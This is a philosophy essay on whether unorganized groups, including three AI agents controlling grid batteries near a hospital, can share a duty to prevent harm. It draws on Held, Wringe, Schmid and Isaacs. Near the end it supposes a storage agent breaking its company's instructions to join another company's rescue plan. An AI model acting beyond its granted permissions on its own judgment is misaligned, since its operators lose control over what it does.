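# Can a group of unorganized AI agents share a duty to prevent harm?

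## The question and the terms it needs

In moral philosophy, a collective obligation is a duty that several agents have together, even if none of them has the duty alone. Many philosophers accept that a company or a state can have duties, because it has procedures for forming a view and acting on it. They disagree about groups without such procedures, such as the witnesses of an assault who could safely stop it only by stepping in together, or all the people whose emissions warm the climate. Much of the debate goes back to a 1970 paper by Virginia Held. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are running AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions such as calling tools or sending messages. Several AI agents may be able to prevent a harm although no organization, leader or plan connects them.

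An *unstructured group* is a set of agents with no procedure for making decisions as a group. A *group agent* is a group organized well enough to count as an agent itself. "Duty" and "obligation" both mean what morality requires of an agent, all things considered.

### Three batteries and a hospital

In a hypothetical case, three AI agents, A, B and C, work for different companies, and each controls a battery store on the same regional electricity grid. After a fault on the grid, a hospital will lose power unless at least two of the stores release power within ten minutes. Any two would be enough. Each agent has the authority to release power and to post on a status page that all three can read, but nobody has told them to work together.

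The case has three variants:

- **All willing.** Each agent is ready to release power alongside any other. If one held back, the remaining two would still keep the hospital running.
- **One willing.** A is ready to release power with any partner. B and C will hold their charge whatever A posts.
- **None willing.** All three will hold their charge whatever the others post.

"Willing" describes how an agent is disposed to act and implies nothing about feelings. B may hold its charge simply because its company told it to save power for the evening, when prices are high.

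The puzzle comes from five claims, each of which looks plausible by itself:

1. Together, A, B and C can keep the hospital's power on.
2. None of them can do so alone.
3. Nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do.
4. Only moral agents can have duties.
5. A, B and C together are not a moral agent.

Steps 2 and 3 imply that no single agent has a duty to keep the power on, and steps 4 and 5 imply that the three together do not have one either, so nobody has it. Step 1 is not needed for this conclusion, but it makes the conclusion hard to accept. Two agents could have kept the hospital from losing power with little sacrifice, yet nobody has violated a duty to keep the power on.

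Step 3 is the principle philosophers call *ought implies can*. People often rely on it when they make excuses. Wringe, in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, imagines a man whose friend tells him that he ought to come to a demonstration. The man answers that he is stuck in a locked bathroom without a key. His excuse holds even though it is physically possible for him to get there, but it fails if the door is so flimsy that he could easily knock it down. So the "can" in the principle means more than bare possibility.

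Step 4 is the *agency requirement*. *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (Björnsson 2019) explains that the requirement is appealing because a bearer of duties seems to need some control over itself and its goals, a basic capacity for moral thought, and beliefs that guide it toward those goals. A, B and C may each have accurate information about the grid, but nothing turns that information into a belief of the trio or connects it to a decision of the trio. This is the reason for step 5.

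### Ways out of the puzzle

Anyone who claims that the three ought to keep the power on has to reject one of the steps or reinterpret it.

Step 5 would be false if any set of agents able to bring something about together counted as an agent. Wringe thinks this view is far too liberal, and his counterexample is persuasive. In May 2017 Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, the leaders of Britain's two main parties, could together make the general election close, but nobody would conclude that they formed one agent. A more modest objection is that step 5 is true when the fault occurs but might not stay true. The three might agree on a procedure before the power fails, since ten minutes is a long time for software that posts and reads in seconds. But this leaves open whether they have a duty to agree on one, and the objection doesn't apply when there is too little time to do so.

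The word "alone" in step 2 is imprecise. If A can get B to release power by posting a request, then in a sense A can save the hospital alone. That reading may fit the first variant, but it doesn't fit the other two, where no post will persuade an unwilling agent.

Most of the debate has been about what "can" means in steps 1 and 3. Wringe reports an argument by Holly Lawford-Smith that would derive the agency requirement from "ought implies can". She claims that, in the sense that matters for excuses, being able to do something means being able to try it with a reasonable likelihood of success. Only an agent can try, so a group that is not an agent cannot do anything in this sense and has no duties. If she is right, step 1 is false when "can" has the sense that step 3 requires.

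Wringe replies that she has overlooked a second sense of "can". If several people would lift a heavy rock if each made a certain effort, then they can lift it, even though they can't each lift it alone. His main case is a sinking boat close to shore, with some passengers who can swim and some who can't. The crew can bring the boat in if all the swimmers leave it, but one swimmer leaving isn't enough to keep it afloat. In one version the swimmers have time to set up a procedure and decide as a group, and in a second version they don't. If they stay aboard in the second version and the non-swimmers drown, the swimmers can't claim that they were unable to save them, although on most accounts the swimmers never formed an agent that could try.

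This reply is good when each member can see what to do without knowing much about the others, but less clearly so when a lone attempt is dangerous. Lawford-Smith's own example is the German army of 1940. She says its soldiers could not have mounted a coup against Hitler because they had reason to distrust one another. Wringe answers that they would have stopped him if each had tried in the right way. If they had no duty, Wringe adds, the reason might be fear, the risk of betrayal and ignorance of how to do it. The battery stores are more like the boat case. An agent that releases power in vain loses only some charge, and "everyone release" is a plan that needs no discussion. Even so, Wringe claims only to have removed an objection, and a group's ability to act does not establish that it ought to.

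Felix Pinkert's account of joint ability, which Wringe also discusses, is stricter. It holds that several agents are immediately able to do something together only if exactly one possible pattern of action stands out as the way to do it, and each agent believes that her own part in that pattern is needed. The battery case fails this test at first, because any two of the three stores could supply the hospital, and so could all three together. A post that reads "A and B will release now" might make one pattern stand out. Pinkert also allows for indirect ability, in which agents first do something that makes them able to do the rest, provided they believe it will have that effect. On his account, then, whether step 1 is true may depend on the status page. Wringe rejects the belief condition, arguing that a plausible principle about excuses for groups would not contain it.

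Another position is that unstructured groups can have abilities but not duties. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, defends this for very large groups such as humanity or the world's carbon emitters. On her account, an ability helps explain how agents' actions brought about an outcome or might do so, and a scattered population can have one. A duty has to guide action, so only something that can make decisions can bear one, and a group that is not an agent cannot make decisions. This distinction is useful well beyond her examples because it shows that step 4 still has to be proved after step 1. However, she restricts the argument to large groups and sets aside small rescues, where it is hard to say when a handful of strangers become an agent. Three battery agents with a shared status page resemble the cases she sets aside.

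That leaves step 4. One way to reject it is to say that a group needs only the *capacity* to become the kind of thing that has beliefs and goals. Björnsson finds this hard to sustain, because an individual who lacks any belief about a danger, through no fault of her own, has no duty to respond to it, and an unstructured group seems always to be in that position. He prefers to require beliefs and goals only for the most basic demands, which fall on individuals, and to base the group's duty on those demands. On such views, the trio ought to keep the power on because it would stay on, or probably would, if each member did what morality requires of it. For instance, *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) requires members to be ready to do their part in case the others do theirs. Other philosophers require them to care about what is at stake, to reason from the group's point of view,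 or to take steps toward organizing.

One can also accept all five steps and deny that anything is missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* takes this position about blame. When a loose collection of people fails to act, all the responsibility falls on the individual members, so there is no reason to blame the group as well. "The three ought to keep the power on" would then be shorthand for three separate claims, one each about A, B and C. The difficulty for this view is specifying those claims.

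### What each ought to do, and what they ought to do together

The sentence "A, B and C ought to keep the power on" can mean that each of the three ought to keep it on or that they ought to do it together. Steps 2 and 3 rule out the first reading. The variants are a problem for translating the second as merely "each ought to help", as Björnsson argues from a case with the same structure.

If all three are willing, no particular agent has to help, since the other two will manage. If none is willing, A cannot help keep the hospital's power on, because A's release would drain its store and the power would fail anyway. If only A is willing, A cannot help, because B and C both refuse. B can help, because A is willing, and B's help is needed, because C refuses. The same holds for C. Each agent's duty to help therefore depends on whether the others are willing, and in this last case, oddly, the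 only willing agent has no such duty. Yet what the three could do together is the same in every variant, and many people would judge that what they ought to do together is the same too.

A possible repair is to give each agent a conditional duty to release power if its own release would make the difference. Each agent has that duty in all three variants. But where none is willing, nobody breaks it, since no single release would have made the difference, and the hospital still goes dark simply because three agents held their charge. Readers who think something was left undone in this variant have a reason to take the collective reading seriously, but others can do without it.

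Agents also don't share a duty merely because each has a duty to secure the same outcome. *Essentially Shared Obligations* (Björnsson 2014) describes two people, Joe and Jill, who have independently promised different friends that someone will meet Eve at the station. If Jill goes and Joe forgets, Jill has fulfilled her duty and Joe has failed in his. In the hospital case, one agent cannot fulfill the duty to keep the power on while another fails in it, because keeping the power on is one thing that they do or fail to do together.

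Duty and blame differ partly in when they apply. During the ten minutes, the question is what the agents ought to do, and after the hospital loses power, it is who is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* calls these forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. Assigning forward-looking responsibility means charging someone with bringing about a better state of affairs, and the best candidate may have had no part in causing the trouble. A, B and C, for example, did not cause the fault on the grid. Backward-looking responsibility is harder to establish because it is supposed to reflect the will of the party at fault, and an unstructured group may have no will.

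One can therefore hold that the trio ought to act and still doubt that the trio, as distinct from its members, is to blame if it does not. Björnsson, however, is concerned with a sense of "obligation" in which anyone who fails to meet an obligation is to blame, so whoever fails innocently had no obligation of that kind. If a broken status page had led all three agents to believe that the hospital was on its own generator, he would say that they had no duty to save it, while someone with a more objective notion of duty would say that they had one but are excused.

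A duty also depends on more than ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it matters whether preventing this harm ranks high enough among the harms that call for the group's attention, and whether it is fair to expect the group to prevent it. If the same charge were keeping a water-pumping station running, the three might be able to supply the hospital and still have no duty to do so.

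### Whether a single AI agent can have duties

So far the argument has treated A, B and C as though they were people, in which case the only doubt is whether the group can have duties. If they are AI agents, it is also doubtful whether the individual members can have duties, and most writers think they cannot.

According to Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, the dominant position in philosophy is that AI systems can have tasks, which engineers typically assign, but no moral duties. They also have no legal duties, because no legal system treats them as persons. Philosophers have variously argued that AI systems lack sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues' own argument is that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency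 for advanced AI systems*, counts the moral agency of an individual AI system among the controversial kinds of agency and thinks it unlikely that any present technology has it. He separates this from legal agency, which a legislature might one day grant to an AI system without settling its moral standing.

The opposing case starts from what agents do, whatever they are made of. Fourie reports that Christian List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, states encoding how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. A person, a firm or a computer program could meet this definition. Other accounts make agency a matter of degree. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders distinguish interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as increasingly demanding marks of an agent, and Leonard Dung lists goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and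 intentionality as dimensions along which systems can differ. Someone who takes this *functional* view of moral agency will ask how far a given system meets the conditions that Björnsson lists (self-control, some grasp of moral considerations, guidance by beliefs).

The best argument for this approach comes from companies. If a company can have moral duties without being conscious, then duties don't require consciousness, and an AI system's lack of it doesn't show that the system has no duties. Porter and colleagues have an answer. They accept that institutions are moral agents, but trace this to their human members, who act voluntarily. An AI agent has no such members. So the argument works only for those who agree with List that a company is an agent in its own right.

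The functional case also has a gap. Most of the graded accounts measure agency in general, and a system might score highly by planning and adapting well, without any sensitivity to moral reasons. Whether AI systems have even general agency is disputed. Fourie cites Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, who ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves and conclude that large language models are not agents of any kind. The argument from choice, on the other side, has a difficulty too. A can release power or hold it, depending on what it reads on the status page, and that is a choice in one plain sense. Porter and colleagues must have a stronger sense in mind, but philosophers have long disagreed over whether even human beings have choice in the stronger senses.

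The dispute affects the example. A person who is unwilling to meet an obligation still has it, as Björnsson remarks. But if B cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, its unwillingness is a kind of inability. In the variant where none of the three agents is willing, they would then be unable to keep the power on, and step 1 would be false, though the people who configured them could have made it true.

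This suggests that we can leave the moral status of AI systems open and ask what A, B and C would owe the hospital if they were moral agents. The answer describes a way of behaving in a group, and the practical question becomes which dispositions developers ought to give their agents. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a general reason for turning to developers. The design of a product makes some uses easier and therefore more frequent, so ethics has to cover responsible design as well as responsible use.

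The conditional answer does not directly give developers a specification. A person who acts on a false report makes one mistake, but if a developer builds the same readiness to act into thousands of agents, one false report may set off all of them. This could be a reason to make the agents more cautious than a good person would be. A company might reasonably prefer an agent that alerts a human operator first, if ten minutes is enough time to do so.

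The same puzzle arises for the three companies that each run one of the agents, since none of them can guarantee the hospital's supply by designing its own agent well. But the companies are much better placed than their agents. On the prevailing view each company is a moral agent, and the companies had months to write a common rule for emergencies, while their agents have ten minutes.

Some claims about AI agents hold whatever their moral status. For example, we can test by experiment whether agents of a certain design reach a threshold, or leave a warning for somebody else to give. Claims about what AI agents themselves owe do depend on their moral status. Rejecting step 4 for groups does not change this, because the accounts that reject it still require members who are moral agents. Wringe, who defends duties for humanity as a whole, grants that nobody can address a demand to tables and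 chairs. So if individual AI agents cannot have duties, a group of them cannot share one. Aas's readiness would still make sense as a design target, since an engineer can build an agent that releases power once another has committed to do the same. Björnsson's account would need more revision, because it appeals to the care that morality can demand of each member, and on the common view morality cannot demand any care of an AI agent.

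The answer matters most for assigning blame. Fourie observes that no one has been held responsible for the harmful actions of AI systems in security incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, neither the company as a whole nor the developers who set up the tests. If AI agents can be moral agents, they are also candidates for blame. Otherwise, any blame for what a population of them did, or failed to prevent, has to fall on people and companies.

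## Held's strangers who could stop a killing

In her 1970 paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, Virginia Held asked whether an unstructured group could be morally to blame. By a random collection she means people who merely happen to be in the same place. To act as a group, they would first have to agree on a way to make decisions. Her two main cases are rescues that did not happen.

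### The subway car and the collapsed building

In one case, strangers in a subway car watch a man beat and strangle another passenger. Together they could overpower him, and they clearly should, but nobody acts. In the other, passers-by find a man trapped under a collapsed building. None of them can free him alone, and they can't agree on how to free him together. *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (Petersson, 2007) says the victim bleeds to death while they argue.

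Later writers often alter the subway case. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, makes the attacker much stronger than any single passenger, even one helped by the victim, and notes that Held did not. Any two passengers could still stop him. The change matters because if one passenger could have stopped the attack, we could blame each of them for not doing so and would have no need to blame the group, a problem the building case doesn't have.

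Held concludes that the subway passengers can be responsible for not acting, because the right action was obvious to a reasonable person and its expected outcome was "clearly favorable". The right method was not obvious in the passers-by's case, so she doesn't hold them responsible for failing to use it, but they can be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose a method. Doan, in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, quotes her political version of the contrast. Someone who judges that overthrowing the political system is obviously necessary may consider himself responsible for his random collection of people not doing it. If he is sure only that some change is necessary, he may consider himself responsible for their not becoming a group that could decide which change to make.

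### From "they could have" to "they are to blame"

Held's argument about the subway has roughly these premises:

1. Together, the passengers could subdue the attacker.
2. A reasonable person in the car would see that they should, and would expect them to succeed.
3. Anyone who could do something, and would have seen the need for it if they were reasonable, is responsible for not doing it.
4. Premise 3 is true of random collections as well as individuals.

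The passengers are therefore responsible for not subduing him. By the same reasoning, the passers-by at the building are responsible for not agreeing on a way of deciding what to do. They could have agreed on one, and a reasonable person would have seen the need for it once their disagreement dragged on while the man was still bleeding.

So the building argument still relies on the need for a procedure being obvious. This risks a regress, as a case of Petersson's illustrates. Two people find someone trapped under a girder that they can lift only together. They agree that a sudden simultaneous pull will work, but argue about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim dies. A rule for settling such disputes would have saved the victim, but they might have argued about the rule as well. Held's conclusion therefore requires one procedure to be obvious at some point, such as doing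 whatever the first speaker suggested. This is a modest requirement in an emergency, since almost any rule is better than none.

Premise 3 is plausible for individuals if we read it as Held does. She holds that people are responsible only for aspects of their actions that they could have found out about. In her example, which Schmid reports, someone who throws an explosive through a house window is responsible for killing the person inside, even if he didn't know anyone was home, but someone who rings a doorbell without knowing that it is connected to an explosive is not. The same limit applies to omissions. Petersson imagines illiterate shepherds who know nothing about how their society works, and thinks it would be absurd to blame them for not organizing against its regime.

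The word "could" in premise 1 causes more trouble. Petersson tells two other versions of the girder case. In one, the two people can't communicate, so they can't arrange to pull at once, and he blames nobody. In the other, one or both of them refuse to think about what they could do together, and he blames each refuser individually. He appeals here to Donald Regan's principle that one should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best result possible given what the non-cooperators do. Petersson thinks the group itself might be responsible only in the version where they argue about the count. Yet in all three versions the two could have lifted the girder in Wringe's sense of "can", because they would have lifted it if each had made the effort. So to conclude that they are to blame, we need to know why they did not organize, as well as that they could have.

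Held may not have meant to go that far. Petersson points out that she lists deserving blame as a possible further condition of responsibility, then says she will not use it. He finds this misleading unless the writer makes clear that "responsible" means less than it usually does, because responsibility loses its force without any connection to blame. Most of the later debate has been about blame, and Held's conclusions are harder to defend if being responsible implies deserving blame.

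Doan objects that the requirement of obviousness excuses too much. In the standard cases, the victims are helpless, the bystanders are innocent, and a single action would solve the problem at little risk. Climate change has none of these features. If we may hold people accountable only once a clear solution exists, Doan argues, unorganized groups will bear no responsibility for the problems that most need new ideas. This is a good objection to Held's conclusion about the subway, but it overlooks her conclusion about the building, which covers people who know they must do something but not what. The objection still has some force, because people facing climate change may disagree as deeply about what sort of group to form as about what to do.

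### Whether every member shares the blame

Held thinks that if a random collection of people is morally responsible for failing to do something, then so is every member, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid has two objections.

His first point is that it is hard to say what each passenger failed to do. In his version of the case, a passenger had no duty to go to the victim's aid alone, because she would have put herself in danger, and no duty to subdue the attacker, because she was unable to. She may well have failed to rouse the others, but that individual failure is different from the group's failure to stop the attack. Held herself allows that everyone might be responsible for not trying to form a group while nobody is responsible for not doing what the group should have done. Schmid (2017), in *Holding Random Collections Collectively Responsible*, calls the result a responsibility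 gap. We can blame people for not organizing, as do philosophers who now speak of a "collectivization duty", but this leaves nobody to blame for the failure to intervene.

The other objection concerns a passenger who does everything right. She calls the police and asks the other passengers who will help her. They avoid her eyes, and the victim suffers further injuries before the police board at the next station. She deserves no blame, so not every member of the group can deserve a share. We also can't exclude her from the group that failed, because the others should have acted with her. Schmid concludes that if the group is responsible, its responsibility must be a kind that can't be divided among the members.

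The "if" matters because an individualist can say that each of the other passengers is to blame for refusing, and that there is no further blame. Schmid chooses not to argue against this option in the earlier paper. His later point about the gap counts against it, but not decisively, because the refusals already explain why the attack went on, and if enough passengers had done their duty to organize, they would have stopped it. The remaining disagreement is about what to accuse the passengers of. Many people find "you let him be strangled" truer than "you did not speak up", and there is a gap to fill only for those who feel this difference.

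### Whether a random collection can omit anything

Premise 4 has drawn the most general objections. Many critics hold that an action must begin with an intention, and that a collection of strangers has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes R. S. Downie, who held that moral responsibility requires a morally faulty decision, which only individuals can make. Others object that collective blame is unfair. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility barbarous because it makes people answer for the conduct of others. Stephen Sverdlik argued that it is unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend.

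Sverdlik's principle is too strong because it would excuse the man who threw the explosive into a house he carelessly assumed was empty. Lewis's worry is better founded, as Schmid's example of the diligent passenger shows. It counts against Held's claim that blame passes to every member, but it leaves open whether the group can be responsible. Downie's objection is the hardest to answer, because the subway passengers made no decision as a group.

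Stanley Bates replied in 1971 that Held's groups are less random than she suggests, because people who face the same challenge and can talk to each other already stand in a relation. Petersson reports that Bates also noticed that the groups in her cases discuss what they might do and have at least an informal way of deciding. This makes her conclusions easier to accept but less interesting, since they would no longer apply to people with nothing in common but their ability to help. In reply to Larry May, another defender of Held's position, David Copp thought more generally that a collective can be responsible for failing to act only if it has whatever collective action requires.

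Another reply, from Torbjörn Tännsjö, is to construct the group's attitudes by adding up those of its members. On his view, any set of people counts as an agent. Petersson answers that we can't predict what the group will do from even a complete list of what its members believe and want. The same preferences can lead to different decisions under majority rule and unanimity, so we would also need to know the group's decision procedure, and a random collection of people doesn't have one.

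Petersson proposes a weak condition on agency. A group's inaction is a joint omission only if we can explain it by attitudes in which the members treat the group as a single cause, much as we treat an acid as one thing that acts on a metal. The members don't need a shared intention or procedure. The passers-by at the building meet this condition because each of them is thinking about what they could do together and responds wrongly to those options. Petersson thinks it may then be fair to hold them co-responsible for the death, even if no single omission made a difference.

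Subway passengers who never ask themselves what they could do together, however, don't meet the condition, so it supports Held's conclusion about the building better than her conclusion about the subway. This is awkward, because the people at the building were at least trying to help and the passengers were not. Petersson can reply that each silent passenger is individually to blame for refusing to consider the options they had together, and that this may be just as serious as collective blame. But then collective blame doesn't measure how badly people behaved, and we might wonder how much we need it.

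### Schmid's plural knowledge

Schmid starts from Held's remark that a responsible agent must be aware of what it is doing. Held adds that a random collection of people can have such awareness without any mysterious group mind, because we sometimes say that a crowd knows something even when we can't say who in it knows. Schmid thinks Held has missed what kind of awareness responsibility requires.

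Schmid adapts a story about the physicist Ernst Mach, who boarded a bus, saw a shabbily dressed man and didn't realize that he was looking at himself in a mirror. In Schmid's version, Mach sees the man rudely blocking an elderly passenger and disapproves, but he doesn't step aside because he doesn't know that he is the man. Schmid then extends this to a group. The passengers in a subway car look out at an unlit train running alongside, and its windows reflect their own car. They see a man attacking his victim while the other passengers stare out of the windows, and they are outraged at those passengers. They have all the relevant facts except that they are the people they condemn.

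In Schmid's terms, the strangers lack plural self-awareness, the knowledge that this is something *we* are failing to do. Individuals have this awareness only together, and he denies that it consists of each person's self-awareness plus information about the others. It requires joint attention to what is happening. When a group has it, or should have had it, the group is responsible even if nobody has organized anything. Schmid concludes that such a group is already an agent, though an unorganized one. He therefore keeps the agency requirement but counts the strangers in a subway car as an agent.

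Miljana Milojević, a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, objected in discussion that the strangers would need one responsibility to form a group and another to act as a group. If they never form the group, no agent exists to have the second responsibility. Schmid has to answer that joint awareness is enough to create the agent. His example of the mirrored train does show a real difference, since people who discover that *they* are the bystanders have learned something that bears on what they should do. However, each passenger could learn this separately by recognizing herself and the others in the reflection, so the example does not prove that there is a further, irreducibly plural kind of knowledge. His treatment of the diligent passenger raises another doubt. He says that the group's responsibility is transferred to the person who refused to help her, who is then doubly guilty, but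 an individualist would also blame that person and nobody else.

### Responsibility without a duty

Even if only agents can have duties, it may be possible to hold a group responsible when it isn't an agent. Collins denied that unstructured groups have duties because a duty must be able to guide a decision. But a judgment of responsibility comes after the event, when there is no decision left to guide.

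Sara Rachel Chant supports this view with the case of a standoff. Three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave the last sip of water from his flask, but whoever lowers his gun puts everyone in danger. Chant argues that none of them is individually responsible for the child's death, but that the three are collectively responsible even though they are not a collective agent. Schmid replies that she has not explained what makes the failure to save the child theirs as a collection.

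Another problem is that letting something happen is a moral failure only if someone ought to have prevented it. In the subway case, the members' own duties to speak up might meet this condition, but Chant stipulates that nobody in the standoff has to lower his gun. If the group had no duty either, we can say only that the outcome was terrible and that the three could have prevented it together. The same is true of the two people at the girder who couldn't communicate, and we don't blame them.

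A defender of responsibility without duty might accept this and give up blame. Tännsjö compares collective responsibility to strict liability, under which a manufacturer has to pay for damage from an unsafe product whether or not it was at fault. Petersson replies that the law sets aside the question of guilt in these cases mainly to secure compensation and prevent harm. Strict liability would make every pair of people who didn't lift the girder liable, including those who had never heard of the accident. Lawyers usually limit strict liability to foreseeable harm, but Petersson thinks that even with this limit, many people who have done nothing wrong would be liable.

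So it makes sense to hold a group responsible without a duty when deciding who should pay or change their ways, but it is hard to defend blaming the group on that basis. Anyone who blames the group should also accept that it had a duty. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, argues that people in random groups can hold duties jointly, though only in rare circumstances.

### What would be obvious to a storage agent

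Suppose the three storage agents were moral agents and they let the hospital lose power. Whether Held would treat them like the subway passengers depends on what each could have worked out. At least two of them should release power, which is a simple joint action. An agent could infer this if its inputs covered the fault, the threat to the hospital, the need for two stores, and the other agents' charge and authority. If the alert went to a log that A never receives, A is like the person who rings the doorbell, and we should ask who chose its inputs. If A received the alert and drew no conclusion from it, A is more like the man with the explosive.

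The reasonable person standard needs some adjustment for AI agents. A natural substitute is to ask what a well-functioning agent with the same data and permissions would conclude. Such an agent can read every message within seconds, so we could expect it to notice more than a frightened passenger would. But it can't look out of a window to check whether the hospital's lights are flickering, and a forged alert may look exactly like a real one. So what is obvious to it depends heavily on whether it can authenticate its messages.

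Even then, the obvious choice for the three together may not be obvious for A alone. In the variant where B and C will hold their charge, A can see that all three should release power together, but also that its own release would be wasted. If A posts an appeal and nobody answers, it is in the position of Schmid's diligent passenger.

A software agent could make a mistake much like Mach's. It might read that "stores 1, 2 and 3 can supply the hospital" without realizing that store 1 is the battery it controls. Engineers can test for this, but it is much less clear how anyone would test for plural self-awareness. The status page can show A that B and C have read the alert, and show them that A has, but on Schmid's view no amount of such information gives the agents knowledge of what *we* should do. The acknowledgments may still be enough to save the hospital.

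Held's other conclusion applies if the method is in doubt. Suppose two stores releasing at once would trip a breaker, so one has to start first, and each agent posts a different order. The agents are now like the passers-by at the building. To form a group within ten minutes, A could post a deadline of, say, three minutes for deciding, and a rule that the earliest plan on the page stands unless someone reports a technical reason it would fail. B and C would each post that they accept, and all three would follow the plan the rule selects. The agent controlling the second store would check that the first had started before releasing its own charge. The group could dissolve as soon as the hospital was safe.

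If A and B post different rules at the same moment, they are back to choosing between "three" and "ten". The page's timestamps could break the tie if every agent treats them as decisive, and developers could agree on that default in advance.

Held's strangers also had no employers, whereas each storage agent works for a company. The agent is permitted to release power and post messages, but perhaps not to carry out a plan written by another company's agent. Without that permission, it might have to break its instructions to join the group. It could still post that it will release power at minute five if another store confirms. This offer doesn't give the group the decision procedure that Held asked of the people at the building, but one confirmation would be enough to keep the hospital running.

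## Isaacs on groups that have not yet formed

Held asked whom we can blame after strangers fail to carry out a rescue. In *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts*, Tracy Isaacs (2011) asks how people who are not yet a group can work out, while there is still time to act, what each of them should do. She answers that they can reason from the duty their group would have if it existed.

### Six children on a raft

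In what Isaacs calls the Coordinated Bystander Case, four people are relaxing on a riverbank when a raft carrying six children runs into rapids above a waterfall. The children are unlikely to survive if they go over the waterfall. No bystander can make a difference alone, but there is an obvious way for the four of them to divert the raft into calmer water and save every child, at little risk to themselves.

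Isaacs contrasts the raft case with a simpler rescue, in which one child is drowning and any of several bystanders could pull the child out. Each bystander has a duty to rescue the child unless somebody else does, and that duty can be stated without mentioning a group. If nobody rescues the child, each bystander has failed. In the raft case, no such instruction is available, because no one can set out to divert the raft alone. But the four can see at once what they could do together, so Isaacs proposes that each of them start from that.

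Isaacs begins with groups that already exist, and she thinks two kinds of them are agents. An organization, such as a university, has decision procedures and defined roles that outlast its particular members. A goal-oriented collective is looser. In a review of Isaacs's book, also titled *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts*, King explains that the members of such a collective share a goal and each intentionally does a part, as when two people take a walk together or a stadium crowd does the wave. Both kinds of group can have obligations, which shape what their members owe. For example, a company's duty to pay its employees gives the payroll staff their tasks. The company's duties may also require more of employees than their job descriptions do. If the company is failing in those duties, an employee may have to blow the whistle.

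The bystanders on the riverbank are not yet a group of either kind. Isaacs calls them a *putative group*, a term she takes from Larry May. She hesitates to say that such a group has an obligation, since she thinks obligations belong to agents. She says it has a *putative obligation*, the one it would have if its members came together. This is her main change to Held's view, on which the strangers themselves could be held responsible.

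Isaacs then claims that a putative obligation guides individuals exactly as an actual one would. Each bystander should join the others in diverting the raft. One who walks away has failed to do her part in an effort that would have saved the children, though nobody could expect her to save them by herself. Isaacs says the same about someone who thinks one person makes no difference to global warming and so does nothing about it.

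### Whether a hypothetical duty can bind anyone

In his reply to May, Copp also raises a difficulty for putative groups, those that have not yet formed. Collective action is supposed to require shared goals, some solidarity or a way of deciding, but developing these is itself collective action. If strangers can develop them without already having them, it is unclear why collective action requires them. Isaacs replies that becoming a group takes less than acting as one. Two people who decide to go for a walk had nothing binding them a moment before, and a stadium wave starts with a few enthusiasts in one section and spreads without a plan. This answers Copp convincingly, because it shows that groups do form without these things already in place. But both examples involve people who can see one another and lose almost nothing if the attempt fails.

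King's objection is harder to answer. In his version of the rescue, a family's boat has capsized and saving them takes at least four people. The obligation supposedly belongs to the group that ought to carry out the rescue, but we identify a goal-oriented collective by what its members do together, so we can't identify one before anyone attempts the rescue. If ten people are on the shore, many different sets of four could form. King finds it odd that a group that doesn't exist should have an obligation. Each onlooker may have a duty to help form a group, but someone who rejects collective obligations altogether can also accept that.

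The word "putative" is meant to avoid this problem, but it is unclear why a duty that nobody has should bind the people on the riverbank. Someone who is not a surgeon would have a duty to operate on a patient if she were one, but nothing follows about what she should do now. Unlike her, the bystanders can form their group within seconds, and the children will probably die if they don't. But those two facts already give each bystander a reason to help, whether or not the group has a duty.

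It seems best, then, to read the putative obligation as a way of finding out what to do rather than as the source of the duty to do it. Much of what Isaacs writes fits this reading. She describes the group's obligation as a lens that brings the individual's into focus, and says it gives people a foothold for seeing what is possible. An individualist could accept all this and deny only that we need to call what we see through the lens an "obligation".

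### What has to be clear, and to whom

Isaacs needs some limit on putative groups. The Queen of England, a colleague on the second floor and Isaacs's third-grade teacher could probably have done some good together, but it would be absurd to conclude that they ought to have found one another and done it. Isaacs therefore borrows Held's reasonable person and holds that a putative obligation exists only if it is clear to such a person what the group would be and what it would do. Both are clear in the river case, but neither is clear in the case of the Queen, the colleague and the teacher.

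This is enough to exclude silly groups, but not to determine what each member should do. In *So What's My Part?*, Schulz (2023) compares a collective duty to party guests' shared entitlement to a whole birthday cake. The guests know that they needn't save a slice for an absent friend, but not how much each of them should take. To derive individual duties from a collective one, we also need a principle for dividing the work, and Schulz points out that philosophers have rarely discussed which principle is fair.

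Isaacs does not say how the bystanders would divert the raft. Suppose two of them have to hold a rope while the other two wade out. All four may see this and still not know who should wade. Almost any division would work, but they need to agree on one, and they may waste the last few seconds if two people reach for the same end of the rope. So the last step of her argument works only if each person's part is clear or there is an obvious way to assign the parts.

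It also matters who sees the solution. If only one of the four bystanders notices the rope, she knows what they should all do, but the others have no reason to join her until she points it out. A reasonable person on a bridge overhead might see the whole plan while the people who have to carry it out each see only a piece. They can follow the plan only if each of them sees enough of it and has some reason to think the others do too.

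The three storage agents nearly meet these conditions, since the status page identifies the group and "everyone release" specifies each agent's part.

Isaacs says that when the solution is unclear, there is no putative obligation through which to understand individual contributions. In Held's example of a collapsed building, there could at most be a putative obligation to agree on a method.

### Wringe's case for an obligation now

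Wringe thinks we can drop the word "putative". According to his *Collective Obligations*, Isaacs holds that a collective must be an agent to have obligations, and Wringe does not. Wringe also denies that just any collection can have them.

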